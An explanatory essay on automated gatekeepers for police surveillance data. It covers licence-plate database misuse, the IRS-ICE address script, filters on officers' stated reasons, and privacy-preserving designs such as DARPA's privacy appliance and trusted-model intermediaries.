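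Other hybrids let the model decide the vague elements. *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Korean Criminal Law* (2026) describes a proposal, based on H. L. A. Hart's legal philosophy, to send easy cases under straightforward statutory rules to a deterministic engine and use more flexible methods for the rest. *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (von Cossel, 2026) makes a similar division within a single case. A lawyer draws the offence as a tree of elements joined by "and" and "or", a model answers yes or no for each vague element, and ordinary logic combines the answers.

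The models had to judge whether German social media posts broke the law against incitement to hatred. With the three best models, 80 to 86% of the posts that the tree flagged were illegal according to the reference labels, and it caught 82 to 89% of the illegal ones. GPT-5 mini, one of the weaker models, caught only 14% of the illegal posts with the tree. The three best models did much worse when given the law, the definitions and the logic in one long prompt. At best, 49% of the posts they flagged were illegal. Since the long prompt contained much the same law, the gain seems to come from forcing the final answer to agree with the separate findings. The result deserves some caution because von Cossel belongs to the company behind the method, most of the labels came from laypeople, and the models are no longer current.

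von Cossel also points out that a single wrong "no" on a required element defeats the whole result. Suppose an access rule has four required elements and a model judges each correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors. It will permit a lawful request only 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of the time. If a request fails on exactly one element, the model will wrongly permit it about 4% of the time (0.05 × 0.95³). A chain of "and" conditions thus pushes the errors towards wrongful refusal. An "or" does the opposite. If the rule reads "warrant or emergency", one wrong "yes" on the emergency element lets the request through whatever the other fields contain.

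### Translating the statute behind the warrant

A clerk can check the fields of one warrant in a minute, but statutes and agency procedures are longer, so several research groups use language models to draft code for the rules they contain. In *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026), a model turns Article 6 of the GDPR, which lists the lawful grounds for using personal data in the EU, into if-then rules and matching program code. Legal experts then correct the result.

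*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026), which deals with traffic law, adds a step in which the model writes out the circumstances that a rule takes for granted, such as road markings, before producing any logic. For the burglary warrant, the model would write down the assumption that the plate was on the right car, and a lawyer could then see it and strike it out. But the model could also use this step to add assumptions that the law doesn't make.

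To test this kind of drafting, Graus had GPT-5.1 rewrite the Dutch rule sets from the legal text, then ran the old and new versions on the same 13,080 test cases. For the average rule set, the two versions agreed on 51 to 53% of the cases, even though the model was given the inputs and outputs to use. The best of five attempts matched the original completely for a third of the sets. OpenAI has since superseded GPT-5.1, and the study switched off the model's step-by-step reasoning, so current systems may well do better.

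In one failure, the rewritten rules on wind turbine noise had almost the same structure as the official ones but gave the same answer in only 30% of cases. A lawyer who compared the two diagrams might have approved the new one. Running test cases exposes such errors, and the five burglary requests would be a decent start on a test set for a warrant rule.

*Code-as-Auditor* (2026) has a model repeatedly check and repair its own code, but still describes translating legal provisions into symbolic rules as error-prone. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) warns that ambiguous wording can produce wrong or incomplete rules, and that a compact rule language may not capture time constraints, which would be a problem for a warrant that covers three days. But an agency translates a statute once and then applies it to thousands of searches, so it is practical to have lawyers check every line.

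### San Francisco: a valid account and a missing field

Correct code can still apply the wrong test. After San Francisco police disclosed the 299 improper searches of their plate data, Flock's spokesperson told Piedmont Exedra (2026) that there had been no malfunction or unauthorised access, because authorised users had run the searches. That is probably accurate. The problem is that the system checked the account but evidently not who would receive the data.

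*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about AI agents. Existing protocols can establish that an agent had technical authorisation, but not what legal authority it acted under or whether anyone had validly granted it. The same problem arose between human organisations in San Francisco. According to Mission Local (2026), the intelligence centre that held the access had let the multi-state network run searches at night. This extended the access without carrying over the condition attached to the data.

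Besides requiring users to name the receiving agency, the system could have marked the centre's access as non-transferable. A written warning is a weaker safeguard. Flock users now see a notice at login that the system is only for California agencies, according to a police chief quoted in KTVU's *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies*, but an analyst working in California might read that notice and reasonably think they were complying.

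San Francisco's new incident-number requirement might not have stopped the searches either, because they concerned homicides and other serious crimes for which the outside agencies presumably had real case numbers. To block them, the software would have to check whose case each search was for. The damage is also hard to measure. Police told KALW (*San Francisco police suspend Flock camera network access following 'improper queries'*, 2026) that they don't know which searches produced a match, so they don't know what data reached the outside agencies.

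San Diego made a simpler mistake. Its police had agreed not to give other agencies access to the plate database, but when the system launched, nobody applied the software setting that would have enforced this. For about three weeks from late December 2023, searches by other Californian agencies included San Diego's data 12,914 times, according to a separate report by the City of San Diego (2025).

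### When several jurisdictions' rules apply

KTVU reports that each of the improper San Francisco requests also went to between 531 and 763 other agencies at the same time. A single request can therefore be subject to hundreds of sets of local rules. San Diego, for example, banned access by other California agencies, even though state law allows such sharing.

Suppose the burglary took place in Reno, a Nevada judge issued the warrant, and one of the two districts is across the border in California. The plate, dates and case number all match, but the request for the California data fails because, according to CBS News, California law requires an order or warrant from a California court. A gatekeeper should therefore decide separately for each store of data. It could release the Nevada sightings at once and tell the detectives which document they still need for the California ones.

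Even the content of California's rule is in dispute. EFF describes it as barring such sharing "for any reason", which, taken literally, would prohibit it even under a court order. El Cajon interprets the rule far more loosely and shares its data, so the programmer has to choose one interpretation.

A sensible default is to apply the rules of the place that owns the data, or the strictest rules if several sets apply. This will sometimes block a detective's search in a serious case, but without it a searcher could get around a strict rule by going through the agency with the loosest one. California can do little once the data has been released. In Modesto, police found that their plate readers had live connections to the US Marshals, the tax agency's criminal investigators and a Border Patrol sector. According to CBS News' *Modesto license plate readers shared data with federal agencies, police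 say*, it is unclear how long the connections had existed or whether anyone had used them.

### The tax agency's address check

US tax law lets the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) give certain information to federal officers for criminal investigations unrelated to tax. The request must include the taxpayer's name and address, and the recipients must be "personally and directly engaged" in the investigation or proceeding. In June 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) asked for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people. The IRS wrote a script to process the request.

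The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) explains that the script released a person's last known address if ICE had supplied a name and taxpayer number that matched IRS records. The script checked only that ICE's address field contained a five- or nine-digit number, as a stand-in for a postal code, and never compared ICE's address with the one on file.

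The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) listed examples of entries that passed the script's check in *The IRS Provided Addresses for Nearly 47,000 Persons* (2026). One entry read "NO ADDRESS PROVIDED", followed by a string beginning 99999. A street address with no postal code also passed, because the house number had five digits. In other cases the script was too strict. Where ICE had no taxpayer number, the script required an exact match on name and address, and treated "AVE" and "AVE." as different. The wrongful releases and wrongful refusals had much the same cause, which was that the script compared characters without interpreting them as parts of an address.

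The IRS released 47,289 addresses, of which 42,695 came through the number match. FedScoop's *IRS broke the law more than 40K times* reports that Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly wrote in February 2026 that the agency had broken the law "approximately 42,695 times". But the IRS itself estimates that less than 5% of the released records, or fewer than about 2,400, were based on potentially incomplete or insufficient addresses.

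The IRS counted entries that looked deficient, while the judge counted every release for which nobody had confirmed that ICE supplied the taxpayer's address. ICE may have had the right address in many of those cases. The judge's figure is the better measure of the check, because the law makes the address a condition of release and the script didn't test for it. The government called the flawed disclosures an "inadvertent misapplication" of its policy, according to Thomson Reuters.

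On 8 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the order blocking further sharing under the procedure, which it found likely unlawful. Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that the procedure "automates the review of millions of records without any individual review", according to The Straits Times' *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*. The court also objected that the procedure didn't limit who received the data. A single ICE employee had received all roughly 47,000 responses. The government had argued that an officer could be personally engaged in an investigation that begins with a high-level view of agency data. "Personally and directly engaged" is closer to a standard than a rule, but an engine that only counted cases per recipient would have flagged this employee's total for a lawyer to review.

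Engines handle conditions like the address requirement well, but the agency still got this one wrong because it checked the format of the address field and ignored the content. A language model could have helped by recognising that "NO ADDRESS PROVIDED" isn't an address and that "AVE" and "AVE." mean the same thing. The engine could then have compared the cleaned-up address with the IRS's own record and made the decision.

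### Who decides what the rule means?

Critics of coded law object that the programmer settles a disputed meaning before any court has considered it. The IRS script in effect did this by treating any five-digit number as an address. It applied that mistake to all 1.28 million files, whereas a clerk who misread the law would have gotten only some wrong. The Bloomberg Government column *IRS Sharing Taxpayer Info With ICE Is a Data Governance Issue* argues that loose input standards in effect widen the exception that Congress wrote. California's dispute over plate data raises the same worry, because the reading a vendor builds in becomes the rule for every department that uses the product, possibly for years before a court rules.

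Defenders can reply that written code at least shows how the rule was interpreted. The inspector general could establish exactly which entries the script accepted, which would have been much harder with thousands of decisions by individual clerks. Judges could also review the procedure. In February 2026 the same appeals court declined to block the agreement between the two agencies, partly because it found that the agreement created no binding legal duties and so wasn't open to review. In September it held that the data-exchange procedure was reviewable because it departed from the agreement's requirements. The Congressional Research Service describes both rulings.

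That is a good reply where outsiders can examine the code, but the IRS case shows that they may not get to do so until late. The agency reported the bad addresses to the courts six months after it had handed over the data. An intelligence agency's rules might never become public. The reply is also weaker where a language model makes the decision. A lawyer can read the definition of "emergency" in the model's instructions, but can't tell from it how the model will apply it to the next message.

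An agency could list the disputed terms in its rules, with the reading it has chosen for each and the name of the lawyer who approved it. Until a court decides, it would apply the narrower reading. Under that policy, El Cajon's gatekeeper would refuse out-of-state requests. The city could resume sharing the day after winning its case, but if it shared plate data now and lost, the ruling would not remove that data from another state's files.

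## The stated reason for a search, and how to tell whether it is true

Many access rules depend on purpose, which a policy engine can't check just by comparing fields. An officer may look up a car to investigate a theft, but not to find out where an ex-wife spends her evenings. The two searches may differ only in the reason, which the gatekeeper usually gets from the officer.

If permission depends on the purpose of a search, and the gatekeeper has only the officer's claim about that purpose, an officer who is willing to lie can claim a permitted one and get the data. A more capable model doesn't solve this problem. The gatekeeper has to test the claim against something the officer doesn't control, such as a dispatcher's record of an emergency call.

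Asking for a reason helps with honest mistakes, like those of the San Francisco analysts, and gives investigators a statement to check against the facts later. Flock's network shows how much this helps, because the company has changed its controls on stated reasons several times since mid-2025.

### Reasons in the officer's own words

Until late 2025, officers typed a reason into a text box before searching Flock's network. EFF obtained the search logs through public records requests. *The High Crime of “LMAO”* (Alajaji and Maass, 2026) describes an officer in Goshen, Indiana, who searched data from 82,413 cameras and gave the reason as "idk". International Business Times' *Cops Searched Flock's 19,000-Camera Surveillance Network for Reasons Like 'LMAO' and 'IDK'* reports that an Indiana sheriff's officer searched more than 19,000 cameras and gave the reason as "LMAO". Over 30 agencies ran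 more than 6,300 searches marked "TBD", and some officers typed random letters, such as "asdfg".

These entries are a small fraction of the millions of searches in such logs, and a joke doesn't prove that a search was improper. The officer who wrote "robbery I don't remember the case number leave me alone" may well have been investigating a robbery. But the entries show that the software ran the search whatever the officer typed as the reason.

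One advantage of free text was that some officers openly described purposes that had little to do with crime, and a reviewer can challenge such entries. *Les policiers passent au crible des milliers de caméras Flock*, a French translation of most of the EFF article, mentions searches to check whether a pupil lived in the right school zone, to vet people for jobs and to follow up complaints about loud music.

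Officers also have a motive to write less than they know. 404 Media's *Police Told to Be ‘as Vague as Permissible’* reports that a police intelligence centre in the Houston area, whose members include FBI and ICE staff, gave officers this advice. Several departments had released logs without properly redacting them, and a website had made the entries searchable. The centre suggested, without evidence, that people might use the site to retaliate against police. A more reasonable worry is that a detailed entry could tip off a suspect. A gatekeeper could deal with that by keeping the full reason for reviewers and publishing only the type of offence. But if officers follow the centre's advice, reviewers will also see only a vague reason.

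### Blocked words and a list of offences

In May 2025, 404 Media revealed that a Texas sheriff's office had searched more than 80,000 cameras for a woman who had a self-administered abortion. The search reached cameras in Illinois and Washington, where state law protects abortion. The following month, Flock announced a tool to block impermissible searches, including abortion-related ones in states like Illinois that forbid sharing data for that purpose. In *Update to California Agencies from Flock Safety*, Flock executive Colwell explains that if a search contains a blocked keyword, the software doesn't query the agency's data and returns nothing.

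Officers soon realised that they could type "investigation" or even "hehehe" as the reason for a search, according to the American Civil Liberties Union's critique *Despite 'New' Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat*. Southworth (2026) reports in *Sarasota Police Officer Arrested For Misuse of Controversial Surveillance System* that officers at one Oregon department entered "investigation" 111 times and "hehehe" 20 times. A word filter stops only the officers who describe a forbidden purpose openly, and everyone else learns from it which words to leave out.

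In December 2025 Flock began requiring officers to choose an offence from a list derived from the FBI's categories for crime statistics. Colwell says this makes audit reports clearer and helps guard against prohibited uses. Standard categories do make the reports clearer, since a reviewer can sort and count them. EFF objects that the list makes improper searches easier to hide, because nobody has to prove that the chosen offence was the true purpose. I think EFF is right, because an officer who would once have typed "idk" now has to pick an offence, and may falsely give theft as the reason.

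Joke entries continued despite the list. The French translation of EFF's findings includes several searches from April and May 2026 in which staff at the sheriff's office in Harris County, Texas, entered "LOL" as the case number. The software evidently didn't check whether the entry looked like a case number.

### Haines City

Investigators accuse a police officer in Haines City, Florida, of looking up his estranged wife's car 717 times between September 2024 and June 2026. WSB-TV's *Affidavit* lists the reasons he allegedly gave, including reckless driving, drug possession, theft, fleeing police and assault. Investigators found that his wife had never been part of a criminal investigation and that no record linked her car to a crime. He allegedly said he wanted to know where his children were when they were with her.

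He ran 542 of the searches between August and November 2025, before Flock made the list of offences compulsory, so he probably didn't need a list to come up with plausible labels. The entries that FOX 13 News quotes, "Criminal Motor Vehicle Offense" and "Drugs/Narcotics", contain no word that a filter would block. A language-model judge that saw only the stated reason would presumably have approved them too, since investigating drug possession is a proper purpose. But the labels had nothing to do with this car, and comparing them with the department's case files could have exposed that at the first search.

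A newspaper eventually exposed it. On 10 August 2026 the officer told his supervisor about "several inquiries" after his wife texted him that The Washington Post had contacted her. He was arrested the next day.

### Case codes

Flock's next control is the case code, which ties a search to a particular investigation. Flock's chief executive, Langley (2026), writes in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* that the codes have been optional since July 2025 and will be compulsory for police by the end of 2026. Langley calls the results so far "promising" but gives no figures.

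An Associated Press report carried by Jax Today says the code must come from the agency's records management system, the database of police case files. This improves on a list of offences because a case number refers to something other than the officer's own account. But Southworth reports that it is unclear whether Flock will check the codes against those files. Assodigitale's *Flock, l’AI che cerca persone nelle telecamere* (2026), an Italian account of a WIRED investigation, adds that departments could still set up some searches without a reason or a case number from a real investigation.

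Confirming that the case number exists wouldn't be enough either. Investigators in Sumter County, Florida, say a detective used unrelated case numbers to make searches for her husband's ex-wife look legitimate, according to WFTV's *Sumter detective fired, arrested for using police cameras to spy*. If those numbers belonged to real cases, every search would have passed a simple lookup.

Officers can also misuse the emergency bypass, because an administrator reviews its use only after the officer has seen the data. A false emergency is fairly easy to expose by checking the dispatch log, where a real one usually leaves a record of a call or radio message. If the administrator reads only the officer's explanation, the review still depends on the officer telling the truth.

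### Screening descriptions of people

A gatekeeper can also examine what the officer is searching for. This is harder to fake than the stated reason, because changing what the search describes changes the results.

Flock does some of this in FreeForm, a tool that lets officers search with ordinary language. On Flock's video cameras it can find people as well as vehicles. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* gives examples such as "person on skateboard". WIRED's reporters worked out how the screening operates from code that Flock sends to officers' browsers, as TechRadar's *Flock's AI search tool for police officers has been reverse engineered* explains. For descriptions of people, Assodigitale reports three outcomes:

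- Allow: the search runs.
- Warn: the officer sees a warning and can continue after leaving a comment. Political, social and cultural expression falls here.
- Block: the search doesn't run. This applies to race, ethnicity, religion and nationality, and to offensive or subjective terms.

Koebler (2026), in *Flock City PD*, reports that logs from a Flock demonstration account show the screening blocked a search for a person with a "Star of David" but only gave a warning when the star was on a vehicle. It also blocked a search for "vehicle a pretty girl would drive". Flock told Koebler that staff ran such searches to show police what not to do.

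The filter probably only warns about political expression because slogans and flags are also useful identifying details. If a witness remembers nothing about a robber except a campaign cap, blocking the search would be a wrongful refusal. But this reasoning is hard to apply consistently, because witnesses often mention race too, and the filter blocks it. A Star of David on a bumper also suggests the driver's religion about as well as one on a necklace.

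Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, objects that political expression is among the speech the First Amendment protects most strongly. Another critic, Kate Ruane, points out that the category is broad and that a warning doesn't stop the officer from getting the results. EFF found hundreds of protest-related searches in logs of license plate searches from December 2024 to October 2025, at least 38 of them by police in Tulsa, Oklahoma. Deepak Kumar, who teaches at UC San Diego, told WIRED that the logs help only if someone follows up on repeated violations.

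Blocking also has limits. Jalopnik's *Surprise, Surprise* quotes a FreeForm search for a "white woman wearing grey shirt", although Flock denies that anyone can search by race. The search may predate the current filter. Even a good filter would have to classify "woman in a headscarf" as a description of clothing or of religion, and an officer looking for protesters can get around it by describing the colour of their shirts.

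The screening would be more effective if the gatekeeper compared the description with the case file. A search for a campaign cap near a robbery, within an hour of it, is reasonable if a witness statement in the file mentions the cap. A search for the same cap on every downtown camera on the day of a march should go to a supervisor before the officer sees any results.

### What software could check for itself

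Much of the information for such checks is already available. Flock Safety says in a press release that its Nova product joins camera data with dispatch and case records. The Western Journal's *Flock AI Tool Finds You Without a Name or Plate*, which draws partly on WIRED, says the OS Investigate assistant can use case files and 911 dispatch logs. Flock offers these connections to help officers find suspects, but a gatekeeper could use them to check officers' stated reasons for searching.

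| Question | Where the gatekeeper would look | What would still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist, and is it open? | Case records | A real but unrelated case number |
| Is the officer assigned to it? | The supervisor's assignments | An officer misusing their own case |
| Is the officer on duty? | The shift roster | Personal searches during a shift |
| Does the case involve this plate? | Emergency calls, witness statements, reports by other officers | A plate that properly belongs to the case, searched for a private reason |
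| Is the car's owner close to the officer? | Vehicle registration and personnel records | New acquaintances and former partners whom no record mentions |

Checking the shift roster would have flagged only some of the Haines City searches, because the officer allegedly ran them both on and off duty. The strongest test is whether the plate is linked to the case given as the reason for the search. According to the affidavit, his wife's car was not linked to any case, so every search that named an ordinary offence would have failed that test.

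The test works only if someone other than the searcher created the link. WFTV reports that the Sumter detective allegedly made fake electronic records. An officer who can edit a case file can also add a plate to it a minute before the search. The gatekeeper should check who entered the plate and when, and give little weight to an entry made by the person requesting the search.

Honest officers would fail this test too, because a patrol officer who has just heard a plate number from a witness will often be the first to write it down. So a failed check shouldn't mean automatic refusal. The gatekeeper could ask a colleague to confirm the witness's account, or release only the most recent sighting while someone looks into the request.

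A language model could help with the comparison, because case files are mostly prose. If a report mentions "his sister's grey pickup", the model can work out that the request probably concerns the sister's vehicle, and the engine can look up her plate. The model can also reject "TBD" as a reason and ask how the car is connected with the robbery. It couldn't detect a lie directly, but a fuller answer would contain more facts to compare with the records, and the officer would find it harder to keep a false story consistent.

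### Motives, and real cases used as cover

Records can't always show whether the stated reason for a search is true. The sheriff of Jerome County, Idaho, searched for his wife's plate about 152 times in one month, according to East Idaho News' *Jerome County sheriff used Flock cameras to search for wife’s vehicle*. He said he was testing the system's reliability before a decision on the contract. Software could establish that the plate was his wife's and that no case mentioned it, but not whether he was testing the cameras. A department can avoid this question by requiring that tests use only its own cars, which would make searches like the sheriff's improper whatever the motive.

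A real case hides an improper search better than an invented one. Suppose an officer is investigating a burglary and his former girlfriend is a witness. A colleague put her car in the file, and the officer is assigned to the case and on duty. If he looks up her movements out of jealousy, his search still passes every check about the case. The gatekeeper can limit what he learns by releasing only the sightings of her car near the burglary on that night. He may still learn something he shouldn't, but he can't track her movements for a month.

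The Texas abortion search is harder because people disagree about its purpose. The Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm that litigates against plate readers, says the deputy was looking for the woman at her abusive partner's request. The sheriff's office wrote a police report about the incident, partly with an AI tool, according to 404 Media's *Texas Police Used AI to Write Report About Using Flock*, so a gatekeeper might have found a matching file. That file would have confirmed that police were dealing with the incident, but an agency in Illinois could not have used it to determine whether its own law allowed the search.

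### A logged reason and a sworn application

The Fourth Amendment requires an oath or affirmation in support of a warrant. The officer swears to a written statement of facts, which a judge reads before the search. A knowing lie can lead to a perjury charge. Under *Franks v. Delaware*, a 1978 Supreme Court decision, a court can also exclude the evidence from the search if the statement, without the false parts, doesn't justify it.

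An officer who types a reason into Flock risks much less. When EFF asked departments about the joke entries, some said they had "counseled" the officers, according to TechRadar's *‘I don’t remember the case number leave me alone'*. One department explained that an officer had typed "blah" because "the technology is not moving fast enough for him". Jalopnik's *Cops Are Looking Stuff Up On Flock* reports that an officer in Columbus, Ohio, who entered "idiot" in 2023 escaped discipline because the 90-day limit had passed.

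Officers who misuse the network for personal reasons can face serious penalties. The charges in both Haines City and Sumter County include official misconduct, and WSB-TV reports that an officer in Menasha, Wisconsin, received six months in jail and three years of probation. But prosecutors first have to discover the misuse, and a vague log entry gives them little evidence. If the stated reason is only "investigation", it is almost impossible to prove false. A sworn statement can be disproved because it has to be specific enough to justify the search.

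EFF's *Too Little, Too Late* (2026) quotes Langley as agreeing with civil liberties groups that police should need an active case number. EFF itself wants a warrant for every search of past sightings of a particular vehicle. Unlike a case number, a warrant requires someone outside the police to consider the facts before the officer sees the data. Warrants would also take time and add to judges' work. The logs that EFF studied held more than 12 million searches from 11 months, though many presumably concerned the same cars.

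A gatekeeper could make a less burdensome version possible. For each new vehicle, the officer would sign a short declaration, under penalty of perjury, stating how the car is connected with the case. The gatekeeper would compare the declaration with the records and apply it to later searches for the same car, within the dates and places it justified. The Haines City officer would have had to swear that his wife's car was involved in a particular drug offence, even though the case file didn't mention it. He might still have lied, and if the records didn't contradict him, the search would have run without a judge questioning him first.

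## Releasing an answer instead of the records

A detective with a good reason for a search usually sees more than that reason justifies. Footage of a junction at eleven at night shows the pickup truck he asked about, but also a couple arguing at the bus stop and a man leaving a bar. Under full mediation, the gatekeeper would check the footage and tell him only whether the truck was there, so police could use the data without seeing most of it.

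The gatekeeper could release more or less than that. For the Fresno hit-and-run, the options run roughly from least to most revealing:

| Release | What the detective gets | What else he may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | The pickup was near the junction at eleven | Very little, if he asks once |
| A count | It passed the junction four times that night | That the driver has some business there |
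| A masked record | The pickup's sightings, with other plates blacked out | Where the driver probably lives |
| An edited clip | Video of the pickup, with bystanders removed | Who was in the passenger seat |
| The full record | The original footage | Who else was on the street |

The order isn't strict, since a "yes" about a visit to a clinic can be more intrusive than an hour of footage of an empty road. Small answers are also harder to check, because a detective who gets only a "yes" can't watch the clip and see that the software mistook a van for the pickup.

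### The privacy appliance

In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started Total Information Awareness, a programme to search many databases for signs of terrorist plots. DARPA's *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003), which uses the programme's later name, describes a plan to protect privacy by "selective revelation". Software would strip identifying details from the records before analysis. Analysts would work with this less sensitive data until a pattern matched, and would need further permission to see more.

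The agency was also studying a "privacy appliance", hardware and software that would sit on top of a database, enforce the access rules and keep a record that nobody could alter. An oversight authority would control it, and the public could read how it worked. The design is close to a gatekeeper, but it has no model that reads warrants. The research centre PARC had the contract, and its researcher Teresa Lunt said in InformationWeek's *Data Debate* that she hoped a commercial product would follow.

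Congress ended the programme's funding on 25 September 2003 but spared some counterterrorism tools, according to TAPAC, an advisory committee that the Pentagon created because of the controversy. PARC's first privacy algorithms were due that same month, and the device to guard the data was due a year later. *Countering Terrorism through Information and Privacy Protection Technologies*, Popp and Poindexter's 2006 defence of the programme they had led, argues that researchers should first find out what is possible and the public should then decide whether to change the law. That is reasonable in principle, but the programme's schedule put the protection last. By May 2003 DARPA was trying some of its search tools on classified intelligence, while the automated audit software wasn't due until 2006.

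*Privacy-Preserving Surveillance* (Sweeney, 2005) gave the software more power. Investigators normally see only anonymous data, and the system releases more identifiable data as it detects suspicious behaviour, a decision that a judge would otherwise make. One application was watching for disease outbreaks, where public health law already lets officials have names once there is enough evidence. Crime is a harder case, because most of the people the system flags may be innocent. If it wrongly flags one person in a thousand, it will identify a thousand innocent people in a city of a million. A gatekeeper that releases data only under a warrant avoids this, because a judge has considered the facts about a particular person or car.

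### ThinThread

Before the attacks of September 2001, the NSA had its own prototype, ThinThread, which sifted intercepted communications. By its developers' account, it automatically encrypted the identities of Americans until analysts had legal grounds to see them. Eddington, a former CIA analyst who has campaigned on the developers' behalf, writes that the NSA's director cancelled ThinThread a few weeks before the attacks, while the agency continued with a rival programme called Trailblazer. Three of the developers retired that October. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, they were terrified that the agency was turning their technology on the American public. If they were right, the NSA was using ThinThread's sifting without the encryption that protected Americans' identities.

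It is hard to tell how well the encryption would have worked. The Pentagon's inspector general audited both programmes, but the public version of the audit, *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER and THINTHREAD Systems* (2004), is heavily redacted. Eddington, who has read the full audit, says it vindicates ThinThread's supporters. The Intercept's *Former CIA Analyst Sues Defense Department to Vindicate NSA Whistleblowers* (2017) reports this but also says the question about technology and privacy was never resolved. The developers had complained of waste, fraud and abuse in Trailblazer, and an audit could uphold that complaint without showing that ThinThread protected anyone's privacy.

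### The German filter

Germany has used automatic minimisation in live surveillance. Its foreign intelligence service, the BND, intercepts foreigners' communications in bulk and has to remove those of Germans and of people in Germany. The *Judgment of the First Senate of 19 May 2020*, from the Bundesverfassungsgericht, Germany's constitutional court, describes the filter. The software removes communications that show formal signs of a German connection, such as an internet address ending in ".de", or that match a list of identifiers known to belong to protected people. Search terms then pick out the content worth keeping, and staff check it by hand for relevance and for protected communications that the filter missed. At the time, the relevance check led to about 260 transmissions a day going to the relevant departments.

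The German government told the court that the system could match an IP address, the number that identifies a device's internet connection, to a country with 98% certainty. The filter as a whole could be more or less accurate than that. If a Berliner's traffic passes through a server in Sweden, the system can correctly match the Swedish address and still misclassify the person as foreign. But the list and the other signs will catch some people whose addresses the system matches to the wrong country. The court recorded that nobody knew how many communications the filter wrongly passed as foreign, and the parties disagreed about whether a better filter was possible.

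The court found the surveillance law unconstitutional, partly because its rules on filtering were weak. It accepted that filters would be imperfect, but the BND must use automated ones as far as is technically possible, keep improving them, and delete protected data without trace before anyone analyses the rest by hand. If staff later come across a protected message, they must delete it at once without using it. Parliament may allow an exception only if the message itself points to an immediate and specific danger to something as important as a person's life or the security of the state. An internal manual can't create such an exception. The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Order of 8 October 2024* let a separate surveillance power continue on condition that similar filters are used, until a new law is passed or until 31 December 2026 at the latest.

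The requirement "as far as is technically possible" becomes stricter as technology improves. A language model could read an English message about a school run in Kassel and infer that the sender lives in Germany, even if the address doesn't show it. The BND might then have to use such a model, and software that used to look mainly at addresses would read what people wrote.

### Structured transparency

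*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) offers a general theory of such systems. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces preset rules about who may know what and when, and what they may do with it. One of the paper's examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can show that a bag is safe without revealing what is in it.

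Trask and colleagues name three obstacles. The first is the copy problem, in which nothing technical stops a detective who has a copy of some footage from keeping it or passing it on. The second is the bundling problem, in which the fact he needs comes attached to facts he doesn't, and surveillance video is one of their examples. An agency could have a trusted person cut out the irrelevant parts, but that person would see everything and need supervision too, which is the third problem, recursive oversight. An AI gatekeeper eases the first two problems but also needs supervision, because it sees more than any detective does.

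The theory divides the solution into five parts, which for the Fresno request would mean:

- Input privacy: nobody who runs the system sees the footage.
- Output privacy: the detective can't work backwards from the answer to other facts in the footage.
- Input verification: the footage really came from that camera at that hour.
- Output verification: the software ran the search that the supervisor had approved.
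- Flow governance: nobody can change these arrangements without the agreement of everyone entitled to a say.

All this assumes that somebody has already decided which information ought to flow. Trask and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that a malevolent actor could use the same tools to manipulate people while keeping their data perfectly private. A police force could likewise build a flawless system that reveals only whether a given person attended a protest.

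They also put much of their hope in cryptography, which can compute on data while it stays encrypted. This works well for comparing two plate numbers but is much less practical for a question like "did the pickup's driver seem to notice the collision?", which nobody can write as an exact formula.

### A model as the trusted intermediary

Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, suggest that a capable model could handle such questions. They start from a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth to each other. Both could tell a trusted friend, who would name the richer one and forget the figures. The paper proposes replacing the friend with a model. The parties would agree beforehand on the model, its instructions, and the permitted inputs and outputs. For the millionaires,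 the only permitted outputs would be "first" and "second".

One of their examples resembles reviewing police video. A landlord wants to know if a tenant has wrecked the premises, and the tenant doesn't want the landlord watching. A model reviews the day's camera recordings and can answer only yes or no to a question both have approved. They receive the answer only if it is yes.

The proposal rests on three assumptions. The model must keep nothing from one request to the next. The system around it must control what goes in and out, in a way the parties can verify, for instance with hardware that proves which software is running. And the model must be trustworthy and good enough at the task. Shumailov and colleagues say all three were only partly achievable, and that the resulting privacy is weaker than the privacy that cryptography can prove.

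They also tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, now long superseded, on a task with exact rules, which was to check that no two neighbouring points in a coloured network had the same colour. When the model approved a colouring it was right 83% of the time, but it recognised only 14% of the valid ones. It did better at writing a program to do the checking, which is another reason to leave plate matching to ordinary code.

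The case for accepting the weaker guarantees of protected hardware is that it is much faster than cryptography. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, cite a cryptographic method that takes about five minutes to produce one token (a word or part of a word) with a small language model. At that rate, a fifty-token answer would take over four hours. Running the model inside protected hardware adds less than 7% to the normal time.

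### How small answers add up

Suppose a city has 1,024 cameras and the gatekeeper gives only yes-or-no answers. The detective asks whether the pickup is in the northern half of the network, then whether it is in the eastern half of that, and so on. Each answer halves the number of possible cameras, so ten answers identify the right one (2¹⁰ = 1,024). In the same way, twenty answers could pick out one person from a million.

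Two counts can together reveal that a particular person attended a meeting, even if neither count names anyone who was there. A detective asks how many people attended and learns that there were 12. He then asks how many people other than Maria Lopez attended, learns that there were 11, and can conclude that she was there.

To prevent this, the gatekeeper can refuse the second question, but it has to do so whatever the answer would be. If it refused only when the two counts differed, the refusal would reveal that she attended.

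DARPA saw the problem in 2003. PARC was to build software that tracked what each analyst had already learned and cut the analyst off at a "knowledge threshold". Learning more would then require new justification and approval. Today this would be called a query budget. The agency admitted this was difficult, because people can combine facts in endless ways and get them from many sources. For example, a detective who stood outside the meeting and recognised 11 people going in needs only one count of the attendees to learn that he missed somebody.

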